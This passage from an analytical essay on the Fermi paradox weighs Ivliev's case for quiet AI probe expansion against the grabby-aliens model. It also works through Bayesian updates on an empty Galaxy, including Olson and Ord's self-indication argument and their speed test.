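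After that threshold, Ivliev argues, an AI would expand quietly, because its motives for expanding, such as safety and observation, take little energy to satisfy. He imagines a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1% of light speed. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, and strictly limited copying could produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. The probes would hibernate and rarely signal. Searches for waste heat would miss them, so he recommends looking for small artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

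If such expansions are common, they somewhat weaken the case for the grabby aliens model. Its estimate of expansion speed assumes that we would notice alien territory, but we might not notice quiet probes, and they needn't have prevented humans from evolving here. Hanson and colleagues allow for the first possibility. If alien territory looked only slightly different from the rest of space, they write, we could no longer infer a high speed, and astronomers might find long circular borders across the sky.

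Ivliev's argument that some expansion becomes worthwhile is stronger than his argument that it would stay quiet. His paper is conceptual and has no new data, and a few outposts could satisfy each of his six motives. An AI with a linear goal would also want the starlight. Quiet expansion also depends on every outpost keeping its limits on copying for millions of years. If one dropped them, its descendants could spread through the Galaxy in full view. The AI would therefore need lasting control over distant copies, and expansion is risky because that control is hard to keep.

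### How far an empty sky should change our minds

Suppose we start with no preference between two hypotheses. If expansion usually succeeds, half of all civilisations at humanity's stage go on to settle their galaxy. If it usually fails, one in a thousand does. Let N be the average number of civilisations that reached our stage in the Milky Way early enough for an expansion to have arrived here, and q the chance that each one expands. The chance of finding the Galaxy unsettled is then

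e^(−Nq)

Suppose N is 1,000 if civilisations are common, 1 if they are few and 0.001 if they are rare. If they are common, an empty Galaxy is practically impossible when expansion usually succeeds, and has a 37 per cent chance when it usually fails. If they are rare, the Galaxy is almost certain to be empty either way.

| Belief about how many civilisations there were | Chance of an empty Galaxy if expansion usually succeeds | Chance if it usually fails | Belief that it usually fails, starting from 50% |
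|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly common | Practically zero | 37% | Almost 100% |
| Common, few or rare, equally likely | 54% | 79% | 60% |
| 10% common, 10% few, 80% rare | 86% | 94% | 52% |
| Certainly rare | 99.95% | Almost 100% | 50% |

The empty Galaxy is therefore strong evidence of failure only for someone who already believes civilisations are common. In the second row, it mostly lowers the chance that they are common, from 33 to 9 per cent.

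Many researchers are far less certain than that row suggests. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) give equal prior probability to each of about 110 orders of magnitude for the rate at which civilisations appear. An empty sky is compatible with more of these if expansion usually fails than if it usually succeeds, but the difference is fewer than three. With their range and the two hypotheses above, an empty sky would raise the probability that expansion usually fails only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

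Their own conclusion is much gloomier because they adopt the self-indication assumption. It gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations like ours, and such worlds can have empty regions only if few of those civilisations expand or if they expand slowly. The assumption divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. This raises the odds of usual failure over usual success by a factor of 500, which brings the probability of usual failure to 99.8 per cent. A perfect survey that found nothing would not change this figure.

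The same shift applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilisations face, so it would lower the chance that a superintelligence expands once built, as well as the chance that a civilisation survives earlier wars or disasters. Olson and Ord point out that if humanity succeeded in starting such an expansion, that success would be evidence that exactly cancels the shift, but it would come too late to help anyone decide.

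They also offer a test that we could run sooner. Their reasoning divides the probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed, so someone who gave even odds to limits of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. If engineers found that very fast interstellar probes were practical, that would count against the whole argument, including the pessimism about q. The test is fair but slow, and until somebody runs it, a disputed rule about observers seems far too weak a basis for a factor of 500.

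Finding an expanding civilisation would prove that expansion is possible, and astronomers could work out its speed from its shape. But in Olson and Ord's calculation it would not change the estimate of q, because civilisations might be more common than we had thought. It would also leave less room for an AI that planned to expand from the Sun. Olson calculates that if we saw a civilisation just starting out 3 billion light-years away, and it spread at 90 per cent of light speed, its front would by now have covered 90 per cent of the distance to us. Two civilisations seen starting out at that distance, 90 degrees apart in the sky, would eventually block the AI's expansion in every direction if all three could travel faster than about 76 per cent of light speed.
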